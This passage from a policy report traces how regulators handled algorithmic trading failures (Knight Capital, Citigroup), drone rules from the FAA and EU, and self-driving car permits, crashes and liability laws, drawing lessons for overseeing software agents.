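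Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its systems, in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. Knight had strong financial reasons to prevent the accident even without the rule, so a larger fine might not have made much difference. Knight did not have the automatic limits, which were the parts of the rule that could have helped.

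### Germany and the European Union

In May 2013 Germany passed a law requiring a licence for firms that traded their own money on German markets using high-frequency techniques. Many of these firms had not needed one before, because they had no customers to protect. The law also made exchange members mark orders that algorithms generated. Through the licence, the regulator approved firms in advance but not their individual programs.

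The EU took a similar approach in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, which has applied since January 2018. Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II / MiFIR series* explains that high-frequency traders without another exemption would need authorisation and would need to keep records of their algorithms for at least five years. Article 17 of the directive requires every investment firm that uses trading algorithms to notify its regulator, which can demand a description of the firm's strategies, limits and tests at any time. It also prohibits firms from giving clients direct electronic access to an exchange without controls, which is the EU's version of the ban on naked access.

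A technical standard called RTS 6 sets out the detailed rules. Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it separately from live systems and set limits on the algorithm's orders and positions. A person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it in real time.

The firm also needs a kill switch that can cancel any or all of its outstanding orders, so it must be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Once a year it must assess its own compliance and test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months.

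RTS 6 addresses Knight's failure more directly than the American rule did. It requires a firm to record who made and who approved every material change to its software. It also requires a control that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on. That control could have stopped Power Peg even if nobody at Knight had understood the fault. RTS 6 also requires a yearly self-assessment, which is less reassuring because Knight had assessed itself too.

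### Regulation AT and the dispute over source code

The CFTC tried and failed to write comparable rules for American futures trading. According to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, the effort followed the flash crash and Knight's losses, and began in 2013 with a consultation of more than 120 questions. In 2015 the agency proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required certain trading firms to register even though they held no customers' money, follow prescribed rules on controls and testing, and give the CFTC their source code on request, without a subpoena.

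The demand for source code drew the strongest opposition. A trading firm's code contains its strategies, which are worth little once a competitor has them, and firms feared that a copy held by the government could leak. The proposal also did not require a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court. Investigators, however, may need to see code quickly to understand why a market has just collapsed. In a 2016 revision, the CFTC proposed that its commissioners would have to vote before it could demand code, but it still did not require a subpoena, and the firms were not satisfied. According to CFTC (2020), commenters also objected that the rules were too prescriptive, could duplicate existing controls and cost more than they were worth.

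In June 2020 CFTC commissioners voted three to two to withdraw Regulation AT and four to one to propose three principles instead, as FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) reported. The CFTC adopted the principles that December. They require exchanges to have rules that prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to put all electronic orders through risk controls, and to promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* noted that exchanges might not need new controls to comply.

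The firms had the better argument about source code. The SEC had used an ordinary investigation to identify the function that failed at Knight, and European regulators can ask for descriptions of strategies and systems without routinely collecting the code. This argument does not justify dropping the testing requirements, because exchanges see a firm's orders but not how it tests its software.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

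On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in London, a Citigroup trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 European companies. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how far the order got.

A pop-up window displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, but two hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A last window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Citigroup's trading program blocked another seven orders and began to sell the remaining $189 billion in small pieces scheduled over the rest of the day. Controls suspended $163 billion of this while the program was running. After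 14 minutes the trader cancelled what was left.

By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

About 0.3% of the mistaken order was executed, so the automatic controls clearly had some effect. The program's gradual selling also helped. Human monitoring did not help at all. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and its replacements did not react to 284 alerts. A second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts that team should have seen, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

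Citigroup's London desk lacked the most useful control, a hard block on the total value of a basket of shares, although the equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, had repeatedly told Citigroup about the poor state of its trading controls from 2018 onwards, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). Regulators therefore knew of weaknesses for four years without getting all the important ones fixed.

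The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German company a further €13 million. That company had outsourced its monitoring to London, but BaFin considered it still responsible, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024). At the exchange rates in Zawya's *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*, the three fines came to about $92 million, nearly twice the trading loss. This gives banks more reason to fix their controls than Knight's penalty did.

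### Reviews and guidance in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Testing was weaker. Some firms tested their algorithms in too few market conditions, and those that bought algorithms from other companies relied on the seller's simulations. At some firms, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm about its compliance, with two of the ten firms.

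The review is decent evidence that firms have installed the required controls. It doesn't show whether the rules have reduced errors, because the FCA did not compare the number of mistaken orders before and after the rules. The FCA also did not measure whether the controls made trading more expensive. In late 2026, it still found weaknesses in testing at individual wholesale banks, according to Grant Thornton's *Your guide to this week in regulation*.

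The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published guidance in February after a joint review with national regulators, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The regulators found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but the quality varied. Under the guidance, a block that a trader can override does not count as a hard block. Firms should also check the running total of child orders against the parent order, which would catch a loop like Knight's.

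The guidance is not binding, but it interprets binding rules and addresses two questions that matter for other software agents. Some firms had argued that their trading was not algorithmic because a person approved each order. ESMA says it is still algorithmic if a program chose the price, timing or size. The guidance also covers programs that change through machine learning. Retraining such a program may require new tests, and firms should watch for small adjustments that gradually add up to an untested program. Firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

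### Why regulators could enforce these rules

Every order on an exchange comes from or through a member firm that regulators supervise. The firm can lose its licence, and its records show where the order came from. It may also have to pay for a mistake, so its interests are closer to the regulator's than those of a ticket site that earns fees on resales. In the United States, the SEC can regulate trading across the whole market through about 500 brokers, without finding everyone who writes a trading program.

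This arrangement also deals with people outside the regulator's jurisdiction. If a client with direct access is not an investment firm under EU law, ESMA holds the firm that provides the access solely responsible for the client's compliance. If an unlicensed foreign company supplies the algorithm, the European firm that uses it is responsible. Exchanges can also intervene by pausing trading for everyone, as the Chicago exchange did in 2010, without knowing whose program is at fault.

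## Drones from 2007: prohibition, registration and permits

Financial regulators put conditions on trading programs that firms already used, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began by forbidding businesses to fly drones without its approval and has been relaxing that ban for almost twenty years. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A person can steer it from the ground, or a program can fly it while a person watches. Much of the law concerns how closely that person has to watch.

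### The ban on commercial flights

The ban dates from the FAA's two-page notice *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), which required specific authority for any drone flight in American airspace. The kind of authority depended on who was flying. Public bodies could apply for a certificate, and the FAA had issued more than 50 in two years. Hobbyists could rely on a voluntary circular from 1981, which asked them to stay below 400 feet and away from spectators. Businesses needed an airworthiness certificate, as they would for any other aircraft. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates for civilian drones. It had issued just five, and their holders could not fly for payment, which made commercial use illegal in practice.

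This policy distinguished flights by purpose instead of danger. A hobbyist could photograph a farm with a drone, but a surveyor could not take the same picture with the same drone for work. The FAA knew that some businesses were flying under the hobby circular by mistake. It was already considering a separate category for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight, but businesses had to wait nine years for it.

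In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a drone around the University of Virginia to film the campus for a paying customer. The FAA alleged that Pirker flew it through a tunnel with moving vehicles, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. It imposed a $10,000 penalty for operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly. Pirker replied that the drone was a model, not an "aircraft". In March 2014 a judge at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against such penalties, agreed with Pirker, reasoning that the FAA could otherwise prosecute someone for throwing a paper plane.

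The full NTSB reversed that decision in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). Congress had defined an aircraft as any contrivance used to fly in the air, and the board held that this included drones. It admitted that the definition was very broad but noted that the FAA could choose not to bring charges against model flyers. A definition of "aircraft" that may include paper planes is much like a definition of "agent" that includes payroll software. The broad definition did little harm here because nobody expected the FAA to pursue toys, though hobbyists had to rely on the agency's restraint.

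The board did not decide whether the ban on commercial flights was valid, because the penalty was for dangerous flying. It sent the case back for a hearing on the facts, and Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting fault. By then the FAA had begun granting exemptions under a 2012 law. Six film and television production companies received the first ones in September 2014, and by late 2016 the agency had granted more than 5,000. Staff had to consider each application, even for roofing inspections and wedding videos, and the operator still needed a pilot with a licence for manned aircraft.

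### Part 107 and the human pilot

Part 107, the FAA's rule for small drones, took effect in August 2016 and replaced most of these exemptions with general conditions. The drone and its load must weigh less than 55 pounds and fly no higher than 400 feet, except near a tall structure. The pilot must pass a written test, keep the drone in sight, give way to all other aircraft and fly only one drone at a time. The original rule also barred flights at night and over bystanders. FAA (2019) proposed to relax both limits, and the agency did so in 2021.

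Part 107 does not forbid autopilots. A program can fly the entire route as long as the pilot can redirect the drone or order it to land. But each drone needs its own pilot to supervise it. A company with fifty drones in the air needs at least fifty pilots, so automation saves little labour. The sight rule also limits how far a drone can fly. *Beyond Line of Sight*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that areas needing inspection after a disaster may stretch for dozens of miles.

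The FAA had good reason to rely on eyesight, because pilots avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window and a drone has nobody on board to look. The electronic substitutes have gaps, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Most drones permitted to fly beyond sight use a receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast, but gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters may not broadcast theirs. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can help detect these aircraft, but more equipment on a drone makes it heavier, which can itself affect safety.

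A company that wants to fly drones beyond the operator's sight can ask for a waiver and explain how it will avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers, and it had forecast a commercial fleet of more than one million drones by then. Such flights were still exceptional, although one waiver can cover many drones, so the two numbers do not give the share that may fly beyond sight. A Part 107 waiver cannot authorise a company to carry customers' parcels beyond sight. Delivery companies such as Wing have needed an air carrier's certificate for that, plus exemptions from rules that assume a crew on board.

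### Registration

The FAA introduced drone registration in December 2015. Owners of drones between 0.55 and 55 pounds, including hobbyists, had to provide their names and addresses, pay $5 and mark the drone with an identifying number. Anyone who failed to register risked fines and up to three years in prison. *That Won't Fly*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that about 760,000 hobbyists had registered by the time a court struck down the part of the rule that applied to them in 2017.

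John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the registration requirement and argued the case himself. In 2012 Congress had ordered that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", meaning a drone that someone flies within sight for recreation. The FAA replied that registration was not a new rule, because a much older statute already required owners to register every aircraft. The agency said it had simply not enforced that statute against model aircraft before. The weak point of the approach in Pirker was that, if every flying device is an aircraft, hobbyists had been breaking the registration law for decades without anyone telling them.

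The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument. Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, pointed to the new registration process, fees and penalties, and concluded that the FAA had done what Congress forbade. The court accepted that registration might improve safety but left it to Congress to change the law, which Congress did within seven months. According to Rupprecht Law, whose founder took part in the challenge, the new statute restored the rules the court had struck down. In 2018 Congress also removed most of the special protection for hobbyists.

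In May 2022 the FAA counted 865,505 drone registrations, of which 538,172 were recreational. Comparing these numbers with the FAA's estimate of about 1.87 million recreational drones in 2025 would not show how many owners comply, because the years differ and a hobbyist's single registration covers any number of drones.

### Remote ID and the privacy challenge

A number on the side of a drone does not help someone on the ground identify it in flight, so in January 2021 the FAA adopted Remote ID, which requires a drone to broadcast its identity by radio throughout the flight. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can read the message, which contains the drone's serial number, position, height and speed, and the position of the person controlling it. Manufacturers have had to build the transmitter into new drones since September 2022. Owners of older drones can attach a module, which broadcasts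 the take-off point instead of the controller's position, or fly only in designated areas. If the transmitter fails, the operator must land as soon as practicable.

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot and owner of the drone shop RaceDayQuads, asked the same appeals court to strike down the rule. He accepted that Remote ID could be appropriate for safety but argued that this version let the government track every drone pilot without a warrant. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court had applied it to a GPS tracker that police attached to a car for 28 days and to days of mobile phone location records. Brennan added that some people fly low in their own gardens, behind fences and trees.

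The court unanimously upheld the rule. Pillard (2022), in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, reasoned that anyone nearby can see a drone flying outdoors, so its pilot can rarely expect its location to stay private. Recreational pilots averaged seven flights a month, totaling about 94 minutes, which reveals far less about them than their phones do. The signal travels only about a mile by Brennan's own estimate, and the FAA had no plans to store it. The message does not name anyone. To find the owner, the FAA has to match the serial number to its private registration records, which it may do only for airspace safety and security.

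The decision did not rule out a later lawsuit by someone the government had actually tracked. It also depended on the details of the FAA's final rule. The agency had first proposed making private companies log flights and store the records for its later use, and Pillard's reasoning would have been much weaker against that version. Even under the final rule, a stranger with a phone can find out where the pilot is standing, though not the pilot's name.

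There is less evidence that Remote ID has improved safety. In 2019, before the rule, the FAA received an average of six reports a day of unauthorised flights, but these sightings were unconfirmed, so they are only a rough baseline. Operators had to comply from September 2023, but the agency delayed penalties until March 2024 because modules were hard to get. In June 2024, Congress's auditors reported that the police forces they interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in investigations.

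### Europe's three categories

European Union Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020, sorts drone flights by risk. Hobbyists and businesses follow the same rules, without the American distinction between recreational and commercial flights.

In the "open" category, operators don't need permission for individual flights. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay below 120 metres and keep away from crowds, and the pilot must normally keep it in sight. Flights that break one of these limits usually fall into the "specific" category. For these, the operator must either assess the risks and get authorisation from a national authority, or declare that the flight follows a standard scenario. The "certified" category covers flights such as those carrying passengers, and its requirements resemble those for manned aircraft.

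The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. The open category excludes such flights, but an authority can approve them in the other two categories. A drone that follows a programmed route under a pilot who can take over is considered automatic and may stay in the open category. The test is sensible because checking whether a pilot has working controls is much easier than measuring how independently a program makes decisions. However, it does not establish whether the pilot would react in time. Bank staff also had the power to intervene in Citigroup's mistaken order, but they ignored 284 alerts about it.

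In the open category, operators register themselves and put one number on all of their drones. They generally have to register if a drone weighs 250 grams or more, about the same as the American threshold. They must also register for a lighter drone if it has a camera, unless it is a toy. The camera rule is meant to protect privacy, since a very light drone is unlikely to hurt anyone.

### Part 108 makes the company responsible

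In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule that would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight without requiring a licensed pilot. The trade site DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's explanation that as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease", and that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention for safety.

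The operating company would be responsible instead. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the company would have to ensure that its staff were properly trained, but the FAA would not certify them individually. The company would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee its flights. According to the training company Pilot Institute, a flight coordinator would watch the drones in the air, several at a time if necessary, but would have only limited ways to control them. Part 107 requires a pilot who can take over at any moment, and the human would no longer have that role.

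Companies with lower-risk operations would need a permit, while others would need a certificate with stricter conditions. Pillsbury notes that permit holders could not fly over the two most densely populated of five types of area, and that nobody could fly over large open-air gatherings such as concerts. Some drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load. The FAA says the drones would not need traditional airworthiness certificates, because manufacturers would test them against industry-agreed standards and the agency would accept the results. DLA Piper (2025) advised operators to start preparing training, safety and cybersecurity programmes.

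Putting responsibility on the company makes sense for automated flight because the company chooses the drones, the staffing and the routes, while a coordinator watching twenty drones cannot prevent a software fault in one of them. German regulators similarly licensed high-frequency trading firms instead of individual programs. The weakness is that a company can treat a fine as a business expense, so the penalty may deter it less than the risk of losing a licence, and with it a living, deters a pilot.

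The proposal on right of way is harder to defend. Drones now give way to every other aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108, a manned aircraft that did not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most crowded areas. This would encourage pilots to fit transmitters. But a crop duster's pilot can hardly give way to a small drone that is almost impossible to see, and the two aircraft might not detect each other. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on this issue in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The following month, GAO found that the FAA still lacked clear plans for how drones and other aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

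On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent the final version of its Part 108 rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, without publishing the text (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline Congress had set (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The agency had already published the proposal almost a year late. Until the rule takes effect, companies still need a waiver or an exemption for each kind of flight beyond the operator's sight.

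### A physical object and a single authority

Drones are easier to regulate than most software because they have a physical location. A crashed drone can also leave wreckage with a serial number, which a software agent that damages someone's files does not. In January 2025, a man flew a drone toward a wildfire in Los Angeles, lost sight of it and hit a firefighting plane, which had to land with a hole in its wing. Investigators recovered pieces of the drone, and within weeks prosecutors charged its owner, who pleaded guilty.

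Registration connects a drone to a person. Manufacturers install a working transmitter in new drones, so buyers don't have to add one. Identity schemes for software agents need a similar link between a program and its principal, but people can copy a program, change it and run it on a rented server in another country.

The FAA also has authority over all American airspace, so a drone operator cannot move to a part of the sky with more lenient rules, and one agency can decide who gives way to whom. No single body has comparable power over the websites, banks and online shops that software agents use. Even for drones, the system mainly catches people who buy ordinary models and don't try to hide. Someone who builds a drone from parts and leaves out the transmitter can still fly anonymously until the police find the drone or its pilot.

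## Self-driving cars from 2011: test permits, suspensions and a new responsible party

American drones had a single national regulator, but authority over self-driving cars was divided. The federal government sets vehicle safety standards, while the states license drivers and write traffic laws. Both had written their rules on the assumption that every car had a human driver, and the states changed theirs first.

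### Levels of automation

Regulators use a scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopts it in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both, but a person must watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human backup within set limits, such as one city in good weather, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits.

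The legal boundary usually falls between Levels 2 and 3, because up to Level 2 the person is still the driver. The levels describe what a system is designed to do, not how well it drives. A driverless taxi prototype that drives badly still counts as an automated driving system under NHTSA's order, even with an employee behind the wheel, though Uber had once argued the opposite.

### From Nevada's licence to California's three stages

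Permit systems for self-driving cars restricted testing that companies were already doing. By late 2010 Google had driven its test cars about 140,000 miles in California without a permit, since no law clearly forbade it. In June 2011 Nevada became the first state to authorise self-driving cars, after Google lobbied for the law. The state's rules required two people in each test car, and Google received the first licence in May 2012.

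California passed its own law in 2012 and introduced permits in stages. From September 2014 a company could test with a trained driver in the seat if it had $5 million of insurance or an equivalent bond. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first permitted driverless testing and deployment on 2 April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo, which began as Google's car project, got the first permit to test without a driver that October. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's latest rules do not change this requirement. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco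 at any hour, although city officials complained that the cars obstructed fire engines.

California's April 2026 rules made the stages more demanding. A manufacturer must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). For heavy trucks, which California had previously excluded, the requirement is 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one.

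A test of 50,000 miles can reveal gross faults but is too short to measure the risk of injury. If human drivers in a city have about three injury crashes per million miles, a typical driver would complete 50,000 miles without one about six times in seven. A system three times as dangerous would do so more than half the time. The DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe, and has to rely mainly on that document to judge the risk.

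A company could also avoid California's permit requirement by testing in another state. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the $150 test permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under state law because a person had to monitor them. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took them by lorry to Arizona, whose governor had welcomed the company.

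### Uber kills a pedestrian in Tempe

Arizona required no application for testing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that an oversight committee set up by the governor in 2015 met only twice and decided that further action was unnecessary. The state had collected no safety information from the companies.

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, a vehicle again and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its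 record of her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. It repeatedly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human took over, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision. In that situation the software was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually, instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

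The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on a phone. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision, and named the distraction as the probable cause. They also called it a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and rarely checked the video of its drivers. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

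Only Vasquez faced prosecution. In March 2019 a county prosecutor wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (quoted in Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme. *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (NHPR, 2023) reports that Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

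*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The charge had some basis, because Vasquez had broken a clear instruction. But punishing one bored employee does little to prevent future crashes. Uber made the decisions about braking, staffing and supervision, and no individual at the company had to answer for all of them.

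Uber later changed most of those decisions. It put a second person back in each car, monitored their attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped its software from discarding an object's history. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and that NHTSA require every company to submit a safety assessment for its tests. In 2021, NHTSA took the less demanding step of ordering companies to report crashes.

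### Cruise leaves out the worst part

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and followed a routine for pulling out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet under the car. She survived with serious injuries.

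Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. Staff tried to play the full video to regulators but had trouble with their internet connection. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, because they had decided to rely on the video. The DMV said it saw only the first part and learned of the car's second movement from another government agency.

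On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits, because it considered the cars unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later, then recalled 950 of them to fix the software. Its chief executive resigned in November.

The fines came later and were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million because its crash reports had omitted the dragging. Cruise also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

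Cruise might have survived its accident if it had kept its permit and the regulators' trust. Many of its costs came after the suspension, whereas Knight Capital's losses came from the accident itself. This suggests that the power to stop a service immediately can matter far more than a fine.

The California DMV's 2026 rules also let it restrict the size of a company's fleet, where and how fast the cars drive, and the weather they drive in, when public safety requires it. These limits fall between a fine and a suspension. Before it had this power, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed.

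### Compulsory crash reports

In June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies it names, including carmakers, developers and robotaxi operators, to report certain crashes. They must report a crash if it was serious enough and an automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The order also covers Level 2 systems, so it applies to ordinary cars whose owners use driver assistance.

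Companies originally had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them, but since June 2025 they have had five days. These are crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys. For automated driving systems, crashes that require a tow truck also count, and companies must report lesser crashes monthly, generally when the damage exceeds $1,000. A company that fails to report truthfully and on time risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

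Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that it dropped some reports and did little about companies that under-report. Some of the gaps arise because not all cars transmit crash data. A manufacturer whose cars do may hear of a crash within minutes, while another may never hear of it unless the owner complains. As a result, a company that monitors its cars more carefully can appear to have more dangerous ones.

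The order also does not require companies to disclose how far their vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for mileage. The reports are useful for finding a particular defect, such as a car that drags people, but are not enough on their own to rank companies or compare them with human drivers. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* describes a plan to make it permanent.

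### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. In a 2025 article in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, its researchers counted crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports under the Standing General Order. For human drivers, they used police records and traffic estimates from the same areas, excluded motorways, and adjusted for injury crashes not reported to the police.

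Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, but that figure rests on very few Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could be much smaller. The study could not compare deaths alone because they are too rare, at a little over one per 100 million miles for American drivers.

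The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a second comparison, which used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers in the same areas. The reductions were almost as large when compared with human drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

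There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than the average driver on the same streets. Waymo employees took part in both studies, and the first depends on an estimate of how many crashes by human drivers go unreported, but Waymo could hardly hide many serious injuries from the police, NHTSA and its insurers at once. The evidence doesn't cover other companies' cars, or Waymo's in snow.

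Crash rates also exclude dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to correct their software after some drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Since July 2021, German law has allowed Level 4 vehicles on public roads without a driver. The manufacturer needs an operating permit for the vehicle from the federal motor authority, and a state authority must approve the area where it will run. The owner must also appoint a technical supervisor, a human who can switch the vehicle off remotely.

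The supervisor does not have to watch continuously and may look after several vehicles. If a vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle within the traffic rules, such as a lorry blocking the lane, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to allow or reject. This is a more realistic job than Vasquez had, because the supervisor has time to think while the car is stationary. The arrangement would not have helped Herzberg, though, because a system that fails to recognise a danger will not stop and request a decision.

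Germany's 2021 law kept the existing rule that a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable to the people the vehicle injures and must insure against that liability. The supervisor therefore does not have to pay for every accident, and victims need not work out whether the software, the supervisor or the maintenance was at fault.

### Britain's authorised company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a vehicle drives before the vehicle can legally drive itself. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. It will often be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must have enough money to meet its obligations. Where nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

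A person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge". The Act gives that person immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, so they would not be guilty of speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the system signals them to take over, the immunity ends after a set period and they become an ordinary driver again.

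The British government must write safety principles that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the safety of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo's studies compared its cars with all drivers, so the large reductions in crashes they found do not directly show that a car would meet the British standard. Nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers, and regulators will have to decide many cases by judging what such a driver would have done.

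Regulators can fine an authorised company, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or falsifies it, and senior managers can also be liable. Under such a law, Cruise's managers could not have relied on a faulty video connection to disclose safety information. The Act is not yet fully in operation, which the government has aimed for in the second half of 2027, so there is no enforcement record to judge.

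Both laws determine who must supervise the driving or be responsible for it. Product liability law covers a victim's claim that the software was a defective product.

### Traffic violations without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead.

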